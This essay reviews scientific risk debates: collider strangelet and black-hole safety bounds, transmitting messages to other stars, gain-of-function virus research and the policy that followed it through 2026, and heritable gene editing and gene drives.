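They estimated that, even on generous assumptions, only one in 10⁴⁶ collisions would produce a typical dangerous strangelet. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years.

### What the Moon and the stars can rule out

Cosmic rays contain heavy nuclei and have been striking the Moon, which has no atmosphere and plenty of iron in its soil, for about five billion years. In that time, about 10²⁸ iron nuclei have hit other iron nuclei at or above the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator without destroying the Moon.

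The comparison is imperfect because two beams meet head-on in RHIC, so a strangelet could come out almost at rest. On the Moon, a fast nucleus hits a stationary one, and the strangelet would fly on into the soil, where it would probably break up. Jaffe and colleagues allowed for this by counting only one lunar collision in a million. That leaves 10²² collisions without a disaster, so the chance per collision is below roughly 10⁻²². Multiplying by the 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over RHIC's life gives an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ on the chance of a disaster. The bound is weaker if only rarer kinds of collision can make strangelets.

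| Collisions that could make strangelets | Number on the Moon so far | Upper bound on the chance of disaster in ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, older accelerator's energy | 10²⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ (1 in 50 billion) |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) |
| Gold on iron, older accelerator's energy | 10²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ (1 in 500,000) |
| Gold on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1 (no limit) |

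Jaffe and colleagues took the lowest figure most seriously because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies and considered iron heavy enough to stand in for gold. AI Impacts gives the range as 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻¹¹, which omits the case with no limit. It also wrongly describes 10⁻⁵ as one in ten thousand.

Dar and colleagues avoided the problem of fast strangelets by looking at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some meet nearly head-on, and a slow strangelet from such a collision would eventually drift into the gas that forms a star. If *p* is the chance that one collision makes a dangerous strangelet, each star would contain about 10¹⁶ × *p* dangerous strangelets, and each of these would destroy its star in an explosion like a supernova. A galaxy with 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars would lose 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × *p* stars a year, averaged over ten billion years. Astronomers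 see no more than about five supernovae per thousand years in such a galaxy. Dar and colleagues assumed that strangelets could add at most half that number, or 0.0025 a year, so *p* is below 10⁻¹⁹. The chance that RHIC would make a dangerous strangelet in ten years is then below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million.

This bound also does not rule out a strangelet that lasts long enough to do damage on Earth but decays in the millions of years before a star forms. Jaffe and colleagues thought this contrived, but they conceded that a worst-case analysis leaves "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit". Their case for safety rested on the physics of the four conditions.

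### How small a risk is small enough?

The physicists had at first made stronger safety claims based on these numbers. Dar and colleagues called their bound "safe and stringent" and wrote that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. The first version of the Brookhaven review had bounds ten times weaker than the final ones, and stated that even a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error".

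In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent showed why this was wrong. He multiplied each bound by the world population of six billion. The supernova bound allows for 120 expected deaths, and 10⁻⁵ allows for 60,000. Nobody would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. The claim about 500 million years was a mistake, because a risk at the bound would make a disaster likely within that time.

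Kent also compared the bounds with British rules for nuclear waste, which allow at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people. The same standard applied to everyone on Earth would limit the yearly risk to about 10⁻¹⁵, or 10⁻²² if future generations count. Alvaro De Rújula, one of the CERN authors, told *New Scientist* it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the population. But doing so gives the expected number of deaths, a standard way to compare risks, and his own group had offered the bound as proof of safety.

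After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven authors removed the reassuring phrases from their paper and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the government had approved RHIC based partly on the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

His criticism does not show that RHIC was dangerous. An upper bound is the largest risk consistent with the observations, and the true risk may be zero. Kent said so, and he noted in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000) that the flaws he had found left the theoretical arguments intact.

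Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that people can only live on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival would be unsurprising even if most planets were destroyed. This matters most for vacuum decay, in which space would drop to a lower energy state and the change would spread at the speed of light, killing any observers. Tegmark and Bostrom argued that if such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets older than the Earth. From this they derived an upper limit of 10⁻¹² a year on the risk from accelerators. Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, objected that a strangelet or black hole can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed, so the planet's formation date is no evidence of how often that happens. The objection is weaker for vacuum decay, which would also destroy regions where planets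 had yet to form.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Experts had now corrected each other several times, which is a reason to ask how much a very small number from any one argument is worth. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, answered with a formula. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

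P(*X* | *A*) is the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, and it is the only number a safety report provides. Suppose it is one in a billion, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is one in 1,000. The first term is then about 10⁻⁹ and the second is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported risk, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

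According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. Replacing 10⁻⁹ with 10⁻⁴⁰ in the example above would hardly change the total.

A flaw rate of one in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all of them were closely scrutinized. The supernova argument has about 30 steps, and if each had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one. They also cite the Castle Bravo test as a serious experiment in which the model failed.

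The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues considered the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's more powerful machine near Geneva. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw could be no higher than 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume the chance was that low without a further argument. But a mistake in the supernova calculation would not make strangelets any more likely to exist or to have a negative charge. If the other reasons for doubt are independent, the remaining risk could be far below 0.15%. The formula is correct, but anyone who uses it still has to justify an estimate of the chance of disaster given a flaw.

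Several independent arguments make a safety case stronger because all of them would have to fail for its conclusion to be wrong. The LHC review used this approach for microscopic black holes, which the collider could produce according to some theories with extra dimensions of space. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, expected any such black hole to evaporate almost at once, though nobody had directly observed this process. If it did not evaporate, it would probably carry an electric charge, and similar ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun without visible effect. If it was both stable and neutral, either it would grow too slowly to matter or others like it would already have destroyed dense stars such as white dwarfs, which astronomers still see.

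Ellis and colleagues also had eight years of results from RHIC. Collisions there behaved like a furnace at more than a trillion degrees, as the Brookhaven review had assumed, and searches found no strangelets. Collisions at the LHC would be at least as hot and their matter more thinly spread, so they should be even less likely to make strangelets. Kent had asked for reviewers with no stake in the experiment, but four of the five authors worked at CERN.

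The feared disaster did not happen. RHIC ran from the summer of 2000 until 6 February 2026, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026). Survival alone is poor evidence of safety, since nobody would be left to record a disaster. But the detectors would have revealed many harmless strangelets or black holes long before a dangerous one, and they have found neither. The response was appropriate, as it had been to the fear of igniting the atmosphere. The reviews took little time and produced sound physics. The reviewers were less reliable in judging what risk is acceptable, which is not a question of physics.

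### Signals into space

Astronomers who search for extraterrestrial life have their own dispute, which no comparable natural experiment can settle. Since about 2005 some of them have wanted to send powerful messages to other stars, while others fear attracting a hostile civilisation. Supporters reply that such a civilisation could probably detect the Earth's ordinary radio signals anyway. In 2007 a committee of the International Academy of Astronautics drafted a rule that a broadly representative international body should decide whether to send messages, but the academy never adopted it. In 2015, 28 scientists and business leaders asked for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent more, and at least one more transmission followed in 2017. AI Impacts found the dispute still unresolved in late 2023. The hazard is still an open question, and may remain one for a long time because signals take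 years or centuries to arrive. The response has been too weak, since nobody can recall a message once it has left, and agreeing on who may send one would be a small burden.

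## Research that makes viruses more dangerous, 2001–2026

Since 2001, some infectious disease scientists have warned that laboratory work that makes viruses deadlier or more contagious could start an epidemic, which may be impossible to stop. This work is called gain-of-function research because it gives a pathogen new abilities. Influenza researchers paused some of it in 2012, and the US government stopped funding some of it from 2014 to 2017 and again starting in 2025.

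The first warning came from a team in Canberra, Australia, that wanted to control pest mice with a virus that would make them infertile. The team modified mousepox, a relative of smallpox that does not infect people. In 2001 they reported that the modified virus had instead killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox, and about half of the mice they had vaccinated. They published the result with a warning that somebody might do the same to a human virus, though there is no sign that anyone has. The episode was one reason the US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity a few years later.

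### The influenza studies of 2011

H5N1 is a bird influenza that has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, although mild cases may have gone uncounted. It rarely spreads between people. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his team had made a version that spread between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had a similar result. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains that both teams wanted to know which genetic changes to look for in wild viruses. NIH had paid for both studies.

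In November the biosecurity board advised removing the methods from both papers because it feared that terrorists could copy them. The board had never recommended restricting a paper before, according to Rozell. The Dutch government also made Fouchier apply for an export licence, under a law meant to stop the spread of weapons. But in February 2012 a WHO panel recommended publishing everything, and in March the board agreed. Critics thought it had given in to pressure from scientists. By then the board had also learned from Fouchier that ferrets infected through the air had survived.

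On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that might make H5N1 more contagious in mammals, to give governments time to discuss the work. They extended the pause, then ended it in January 2013 because WHO had issued safety advice and several countries had settled their rules. Laboratories with US funding had to wait for new US rules, which came out that February. These allowed funding only for studies that addressed an important public health question and had no safer alternative.

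The pause allowed time for discussion, but nobody used it to measure the risk. Rozell points out that the new US rules did not explain how to weigh a study's risks against its benefits.

### The accidents of 2014 and the funding pause

In June 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) discovered that its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax. It soon disclosed that one of its laboratories had also contaminated a sample of mild influenza with a dangerous strain. Workers at another government laboratory, near Washington, found six forgotten vials of smallpox virus. Officially, only two laboratories in the world still held the virus, one in the United States and one in Russia.

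Kawaoka's laboratory had also just published work on a virus resembling the one that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people. His university's safety reviewers had not classified the study as research that others could misuse.

On 14 July a group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group warned that creating new, highly contagious strains of dangerous viruses "poses substantially increased risks". Their statement, quoted in ZNetwork's *an accident waiting to happen*, called for curtailing such experiments until someone had assessed the risks. The group included the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson and the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, so the warning came from within the field. More than 200 scientists signed the statement. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that existing laboratories could do the work safely.

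In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for projects that it could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more contagious through the air, in mammals. (SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses.) The government asked scientists who already had funding for such work to pause it voluntarily. The pause did not cover vaccine development, disease surveillance or most tests on natural viruses.

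NIH at first identified 18 projects that might be affected, and the count later rose to 21. Agencies could exempt work that was urgently needed for public health or national security. NIH eventually exempted ten projects, five on influenza and five on MERS.

### Expected deaths per laboratory-year

That December Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated how many deaths to expect from one laboratory working for one year on a contagious, virulent influenza virus. Thomas Inglesby directed a centre for health security in Baltimore. They multiplied three inputs:

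1. **Infection.** US laboratories registered to handle dangerous pathogens reported four accidental infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, over about 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2% per laboratory-year.

2. **Spread.** Simulations and simple models put the chance that an infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak at 5% to 60%. The chance of a pandemic is therefore about 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year.

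3. **Deaths.** Past influenza pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, then about 7 billion people. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the virus would kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. This gives 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths.

They put the product at 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. (Their paper gives the lowest pandemic toll as 2 million, which must be a slip, because it fits neither their inputs nor their final result.) The expected toll is an average over possible outcomes, since almost every year would bring no deaths and a very rare one would bring millions.

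A second set of records, from NIH's own laboratories, showed three infections in 634,500 hours of work. That is about a 1% chance of infection per full-time worker per year, which gave an even higher expected death toll of 10,000 to 10 million per worker per year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby offered these numbers as an illustration and listed reasons they might be wrong. Laboratories doing this work often have better protection than average, and a virus that spreads between ferrets might not spread between people. On the other hand, the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels, which makes the infection rate look lower than it was.

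They also argued that the benefits should be compared with those of other influenza research. The money for these experiments could instead fund safer studies or better vaccines, so the experiments are worth their risk only if they achieve something the alternatives cannot.

### Once in 33 billion years

Fouchier replied in January 2015 with a calculation for his own laboratory, published in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He began with the same American records but noted that none of the reported infections involved a virus, so he put the infection rate below one per 70,000 worker-years. He divided this by ten for his laboratory's sealed cabinets, training and other precautions, by about three because he vaccinated his staff, and by five because they would take antiviral drugs after any exposure. With ten people working there, he expected less than one infection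 in a million years.

Next he lowered his estimate of the chance that an infected worker would pass the virus on. He assumed that vaccination and drugs would make the worker shed 100 times less virus. He also assumed that quarantine would cut the worker's contacts from about 100 to one at most, which gave another factor of 100. He halved the result because the virus was adapted to ferrets. He calculated that the whole chain of events would happen less than once in 33 billion years, and he called the risk "negligible".

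| Chance for one laboratory in one year | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker is infected | 1 in 500 | below 1 in 1 million | 2,000 |
| The infection then spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% | 20,000 |
| Both happen | about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | below 1 in 33 billion | 40 million |

The largest disagreement is about what happens after a worker is infected. Fouchier also thought a 60% death rate was unrealistic, but lowering it to 1% would reduce the expected toll only sixtyfold. His two factors of 100 together reduce it ten thousandfold, and both rely on somebody noticing the exposure, because a worker who does not know about it will not take the drugs or go into quarantine.

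Assume one infection in ten goes unnoticed, and that those infections spread as easily as Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed, apart from Fouchier's final halving. The chance that an infection spreads is then at least 0.1 × 0.05 / 2, or 0.25%, a thousand times higher than 0.00025%. As with the safety arguments for particle colliders, nearly all the risk comes from cases where the precautions fail.

In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) gave evidence that exposures go unnoticed. Investigators could not identify a direct cause for most laboratory infections. In three recent CDC accidents, including one with Ebola virus in December 2014, staff had moved dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they thought it was harmless. The secure laboratory's sealed cabinets and vaccinated workers cannot protect people in the laboratory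 that receives the material. Even when an exposure is noticed, Lipsitch and Inglesby thought vaccination and drugs would make a worker five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times.

They also questioned Fouchier's use of the American records. By a standard statistical rule, even if no virus infections occurred in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could still be as high as 3 / 2,044, or about 0.15%. That is not much lower than the 0.2% they had used.

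Fouchier also could not easily argue that viruses adapted to ferrets might be mild in people, because he had first described his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and the work was meant to predict which viruses threaten people. If ferrets are a poor guide to human danger, the experiments are safer but also less useful.

Fouchier's best evidence was the safety record of American laboratories. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports that they recorded 11 infections from 2004 to 2010, none of which killed anyone or spread to another person. But most of the infections involved bacteria that rarely pass between people, so they provide little evidence about influenza.

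According to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, laboratory infections with SARS led to outbreaks in Singapore and Taiwan in 2003 and in Beijing in 2004. In Beijing, researchers had taken the virus out of high containment because they believed they had inactivated it. Nine people fell ill and one died before health workers stopped the outbreak.

In *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time* (April 2015), Klotz accepted Fouchier's infection rate for the sake of argument and applied it to 30 laboratories over ten years. This gave a 0.03% chance of at least one infection. Klotz assumed a 10% chance that an infection would start a pandemic and 140 million deaths if it did, so the expected number of deaths was 4,200. With Fouchier's odds of onward spread, the same calculation gives about 0.1 to 1.3 expected deaths.

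In *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, Fouchier (2015) called such pandemic scenarios apocalyptic. But he conceded to Lipsitch and Inglesby that his factor of ten for extra precautions was an assumption that needed further analysis, that vaccines did not exist for every strain, and that safety measures could not stop someone from deliberately taking a virus out. He kept his two factors of 100, without which his figure of 33 billion years falls to about 3 million.

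### The end of the funding pause

The government had meanwhile paid Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, $1.1 million for an independent assessment. The draft ran to more than 1,000 pages and concluded that most gain-of-function work was no riskier than work with natural influenza strains. Rozell reports that, for a virus as harmful as the 1918 strain, Gryphon estimated that an accident would cause a pandemic once in 560 to 13,000 years. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* quotes a somewhat lower annual probability from the assessment, 0.002% to 0.1% for the whole United States.

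These figures are much closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's than to Fouchier's. Klotz counted 15 laboratories under the funding pause. Dividing the estimates among them gives a range from one in 750,000 to about one in 8,400 per laboratory-year. The lowest is more than 40,000 times Fouchier's upper limit, and the highest is within Lipsitch and Inglesby's range.

The assessment did not settle the argument. Baruch Fischhoff, a risk expert who helped plan the public discussions, had warned that anyone who expected a commissioned analysis to decide the policy was "just deluding themselves". Critics said the assessment ignored existing data and presented the results in units that hid the risk. The biosecurity board concluded in 2016 that some experiments should never be done, but it could not write a general rule to identify them.

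In December 2017 NIH ended the pause. Under the new rules, a government panel reviewed proposals for research that might create or enhance a potential pandemic pathogen before the research could receive funding. The rules did not set a maximum acceptable risk. In 2018 officials approved further work at Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories. Critics feared that the rules defined risky research so narrowly that they might not even cover the 2011 experiments.

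### The origin of COVID-19

The first known cases of COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, China, in December 2019. The city has a market that sold live wild animals, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a leading centre for research on bat coronaviruses. There are three main explanations for the pandemic:

- The virus passed to people from an infected animal, as SARS had done in 2002.
- A researcher caught a natural virus while collecting or studying it.
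- A virus that researchers had modified escaped.

Many early patients had worked at the market or lived near it, and samples from its stalls contained the virus alongside genetic material from animals that can catch it. Both findings support an animal origin, but nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and the authorities cleared it before anyone could test the most likely species.

The case that COVID-19 came from a laboratory accident rests on the Wuhan Institute of Virology's location and research. In 2018 the institute was a partner in an American-led proposal to modify bat coronaviruses. The US Defense Department's research agency declined to fund the proposal. China has not released all the records that outside investigators asked for. But there is no public evidence that the institute had the COVID-19 virus, or one close enough to have been turned into it, before the outbreak.

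In June 2025 a WHO expert group said the available evidence favoured an animal origin for Covid-19, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident without more information from China. American intelligence agencies disagree, and most have low confidence in their conclusions. In September 2026 Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, a Chinese account of new US rules, still described opinion as divided.

Only the third explanation would directly confirm the warnings about gain-of-function research. The second would still support the most important input to Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation, because an infection would have left a laboratory unnoticed and spread around the world. An animal origin would not show that the research was safe.

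The dispute changed American policy but was not resolved. NIH money had reached the Wuhan institute through EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, and members of Congress argued over whether the work it funded counted as gain-of-function research. The government suspended EcoHealth's funding in May 2024. That month the White House also issued broader rules, which were due to take effect a year later.

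### The American ban

In May 2025, before those rules took effect, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to write a replacement policy within 120 days. According to Huxiu, the suspension halted 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) took more than 14 months to appear and is dated 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for work that could seriously harm society by making a pathogen more damaging, more contagious or harder to treat, or by reviving an extinct one. It applies to all pathogens, whereas earlier rules relied on lists, and also covers mirror organisms, which are microbes built from mirror-image molecules. An independent body must review borderline projects. Researchers and institutions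 that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The ban covers only federally funded work, because stopping private research would require a new law. It also leaves a lot open to interpretation. According to Huxiu, Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks it could turn out too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, said it would discourage all research on infectious disease. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports similar objections from the American Society for Microbiology.

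Agencies were due to issue detailed guidance by mid-November 2026. The 2025 suspension stays in force until they issue it and the review body is operating. In August, NIH (2026) also proposed replacing its recombinant DNA guidelines with a policy that would cover all biological hazards and require less paperwork for low-risk research.

### How much the clean record proves

It is still unclear whether this research is as dangerous as some scientists warned. No virus that researchers deliberately made more dangerous is known to have started an epidemic, but too few laboratories have done this work for that to mean much. In 2017, fourteen laboratories were working on bird influenza viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. If all fourteen had worked without a break from 2011 to 2026, they would have accumulated 210 laboratory-years. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimated rates,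 the chance of a pandemic in that time would be only about 2% to 20%, so both they and Fouchier would have expected none.

The mousepox warning is also open, because it was about deliberate misuse and a government or terrorist group could still act on it.

The government's response was too weak from 2012 to 2024. The worrying experiments were a small part of virology, about 20 NIH projects, so pausing only them would have delayed little other research. The government had commissioned a serious estimate of the risk, but it let the work resume without deciding how much risk was acceptable. It also did not restrict privately funded laboratories. The 2025 suspension was too broad, since it included tuberculosis studies that were very unlikely to start a pandemic. It is too early to judge the 2026 ban, which depends on guidance about what counts as dangerous.

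Better data on laboratory infections could narrow the dispute between Fouchier and his critics. Lipsitch and Inglesby noted that many high-containment laboratories do not routinely test their workers' blood for signs of past infection. Regular blood tests would show how often workers are infected without noticing, and frequent tests for the virus itself could catch some infections before they spread.

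## Heritable gene editing, gene drives and mirror life, 2014–2026

Critics in the influenza dispute were arguing about viruses that laboratories already held. Since 2014 some biologists have tried to raise the alarm earlier, before the first experiment or at least before the first use outside a laboratory. They have warned about edited genes that children inherit, genes built to spread through wild species, and mirror bacteria, which natural defences might not recognise. In all three cases living things would copy the change, which would make a mistake hard to undo. The American policy of July 2026 bans funding for mirror organisms, although nobody has made one.

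Heritable gene editing and gene drives became practical because of CRISPR-Cas9, a gene-editing tool that Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues described in 2012. A guide molecule leads an enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA, and the enzyme cuts it. When the cell repairs the cut, it may disable the gene or copy in a new sequence that the researcher supplied.

### Two appeals in one week

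Heritable editing, also called germline editing, alters the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an early embryo. It can change every cell of the person who develops from it, including their own eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit the change. Editing a patient's blood cells, by contrast, affects only that patient. Researchers had already done heritable editing in mice and monkeys when rumours spread early in 2015 that somebody had tried it in human embryos. MIT Technology Review's *Engineering the Perfect Baby* reported that at least three American centres were working towards it, as were scientists in China and Britain and a biotechnology company.

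On 12 March 2015, Lanphier, Urnov and colleagues asked scientists in *Don’t edit the human germ line* not to modify the DNA of human reproductive cells, even for research. The editing enzyme might cut in the wrong place, or cut only one of an embryo's two copies of a gene. The embryo might also start dividing before the editing was finished and become a mosaic, with the change in only some cells. Doctors can test only a few cells of an embryo, so they might not learn the result until after birth, or until years later. Parents who carry a disease mutation can usually have several embryos tested and use one without it, which is safer.

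The authors also had a commercial reason to speak up. They all worked on editing ordinary body cells, and Edward Lanphier ran a company that was testing such a treatment for HIV. They said openly that a public outcry over embryo editing could hold back their field.

A week later, in *A Prudent Path Forward*, Baltimore, Berg and colleagues (2015) instead wanted to "strongly discourage" any attempt to make an edited baby while scientists and governments discussed the implications, but encouraged laboratory research on how well CRISPR worked and how often it went wrong. The eighteen authors included Doudna and two organisers of the 1975 Asilomar meeting.

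Scientists disagreed about whether embryo experiments would reduce the danger or hasten it. Lanphier's group thought others could exploit such research for purposes other than treating disease. But nobody could have measured the risks they described without it, and experiments they had wanted to prevent later produced the most important evidence for their warning.

Both appeals had critics. Robert Pollack, whose 1971 telephone call had made Berg reconsider his tumour-virus experiment, thought the second too mild. In *Eugenics Lurk in the Shadow of CRISPR* (2015), he wrote that it showed "the size of the problem and the modesty of their response to it". In *Germ-line editing*, the philosophers Gyngell, Douglas and Savulescu called the reasoning behind the stricter appeal "seriously flawed", because when in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was new, its effects on future generations were also unpredictable.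 The comparison with IVF is a good argument against demanding certainty, but IVF does not deliberately cut an embryo's DNA.

Research continued, and that April a Chinese team reported editing human embryos that could not have developed into babies. The edit succeeded in 4 of 86 injected embryos, according to CBHD's *CRISPR Update*. In October UNESCO's bioethics committee opposed any change that descendants would inherit, according to UN News (2015). In December an international summit met in Washington. Its organisers said in *On Human Gene Editing* (Thrasher, Baltimore and colleagues) that it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos in a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was broad social agreement. They also proposed a permanent international forum, but they could not enforce any of these recommendations.

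### He Jiankui's experiment

Tetsuya Ishii, a bioethicist at Hokkaido University and an early critic, recognized that enforcement was the weak point. He had found that 29 of 39 countries banned heritable editing by law or guideline. In Scientific American's *DNA Editing of Human Embryos Alarms Scientists*, published the same day as the first appeal, he worried about China, which prohibited the practice but had a poor record of enforcing similar rules.

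In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Their father had HIV, but fertility clinics can already keep a father from passing it on, so the girls did not need the editing. He Jiankui was trying to imitate a natural mutation but produced different ones that nobody had studied. One twin seemed to have kept a working copy of the gene, and the data showed signs of mosaicism, in which cells in the same body differ genetically. MIT Technology Review pointed out that the loss of CCR5 may also make some other viral infections more dangerous.

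A third edited child was born in 2019, and that December a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had advised against them, but none had raised a public alarm.

In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable gene editing. They included Charpentier and, according to The Transmitter (2019), Berg. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that the moratorium would be voluntary for countries and cover only experiments meant to lead to a pregnancy. The signatories suggested that it last about five years, after which each country could decide for itself whether to allow them, once it had given notice and consulted widely.

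Doudna did not sign the call for a moratorium. She told Scientific American that the time for one had passed and that the world needed international requirements, with consequences for breaking them. A critic quoted in BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* doubted that a moratorium would have deterred He, who worked secretly and against a clear scientific consensus. The critic is probably right about He himself, but he needed embryologists, a clinic and colleagues who kept quiet. Some of them might have acted differently if there had been a plain rule and someone to report him to.

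### The missing chromosomes

In 2020 Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University published the most worrying safety result so far. They fertilised donated eggs with sperm from a man who had inherited blindness, and used CRISPR to cut the faulty gene on the father's copy of chromosome 6. They expected the embryos to repair the cut, but about half of the cuts stayed open. When those embryos divided, cells lost much or all of the father's chromosome. Such a loss usually kills the embryo, and could severely harm one that survives.

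An ordinary test can easily miss this. It reads the DNA around the cut, so if the father's copy is missing, it detects only the mother's healthy one, and the editing appears to have cured the embryo.

Egli's finding cast doubt on earlier successes. In 2017 a team led by Shoukhrat Mitalipov in Oregon had reported that 42 of 58 edited embryos were free of a mutation that causes heart disease, compared with 9 of 19 unedited ones. Mitalipov argued that the embryos had copied the mother's gene. Some may have done so, but others could have lost the father's copy. A group at the Francis Crick Institute in London, working on a different gene, on chromosome 6, found unintended changes around the cut in about 16% of the embryo cells it examined.

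Newer editing tools do not cut both strands of DNA, so they should cause fewer losses of this kind. Researchers still have to show that these tools work reliably in embryos, and mosaics would still be a problem.

In May 2025 three organisations of scientists and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. One of them was the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which Lanphier had chaired ten years earlier. Investors were nevertheless backing the technology. That year at least two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, said they would develop embryo editing to prevent inherited disease. Preventive had raised about $30 million and said it would not go ahead unless research showed the method was safe. In a passage reprinted in Asimov's *The Biorisk Question*, Berg had already doubted that another Asilomar would succeed,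 because newer issues were "often entwined with economic self-interest" and with ethical and religious conflict.

The 2015 safety warning proved correct. Embryo editing caused the kind of hidden, unpredictable genetic damage that Lanphier's group had described, and a scientist used the technique on children before anyone could control it. Little is publicly known about the children's health, so the warning has been confirmed for genetic damage but not for illness. The feared backlash against ordinary gene therapy did not happen, and in 2023 British and American regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease. It is too early to say whether heritable editing will lead to designer babies.

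The scientists' response was too weak. They widely agreed that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo yet, but they set up no way to report a colleague who did. A binding ban on such pregnancies would have done patients very little harm, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested instead.

### Gene drives: publishing the danger first

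A parent normally passes each of its two copies of a gene to about half of its offspring. A gene drive is inherited more often than that. In the CRISPR version, the drive sits on one chromosome and cuts the matching place on the other. The cell repairs the cut by copying the drive across, so nearly all the offspring inherit it.

The arithmetic shows why this alarmed people. Let *p* be the share of chromosomes in a population that carry the drive. If animals mate at random, a share 2*p*(1 − *p*) of them inherit exactly one copy. A perfect drive turns that one copy into two, so its share in the next generation rises to

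*p* + *p*(1 − *p*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)².

The share of chromosomes without the drive is therefore squared every generation. A drive that starts at 1% reaches 47% after six generations, 92% after eight and more than 99% after nine. An ordinary gene that neither helps nor harms its carriers would stay at about 1%. Real drives spread more slowly, because copying sometimes fails, some animals become resistant, and the drive may harm its carriers.

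Kevin Esvelt, then at Harvard, realised in 2013 that CRISPR made gene drives feasible. They might stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year. But a few escaped insects might also change a whole species, including in countries that had never agreed to it. Biologists normally publish after they have built something, but Esvelt, the geneticist George Church and their colleagues published first. In July 2014 they described how the drives could work, what might go wrong and how to limit the damage, and called in *Science* for public discussion and regulation.

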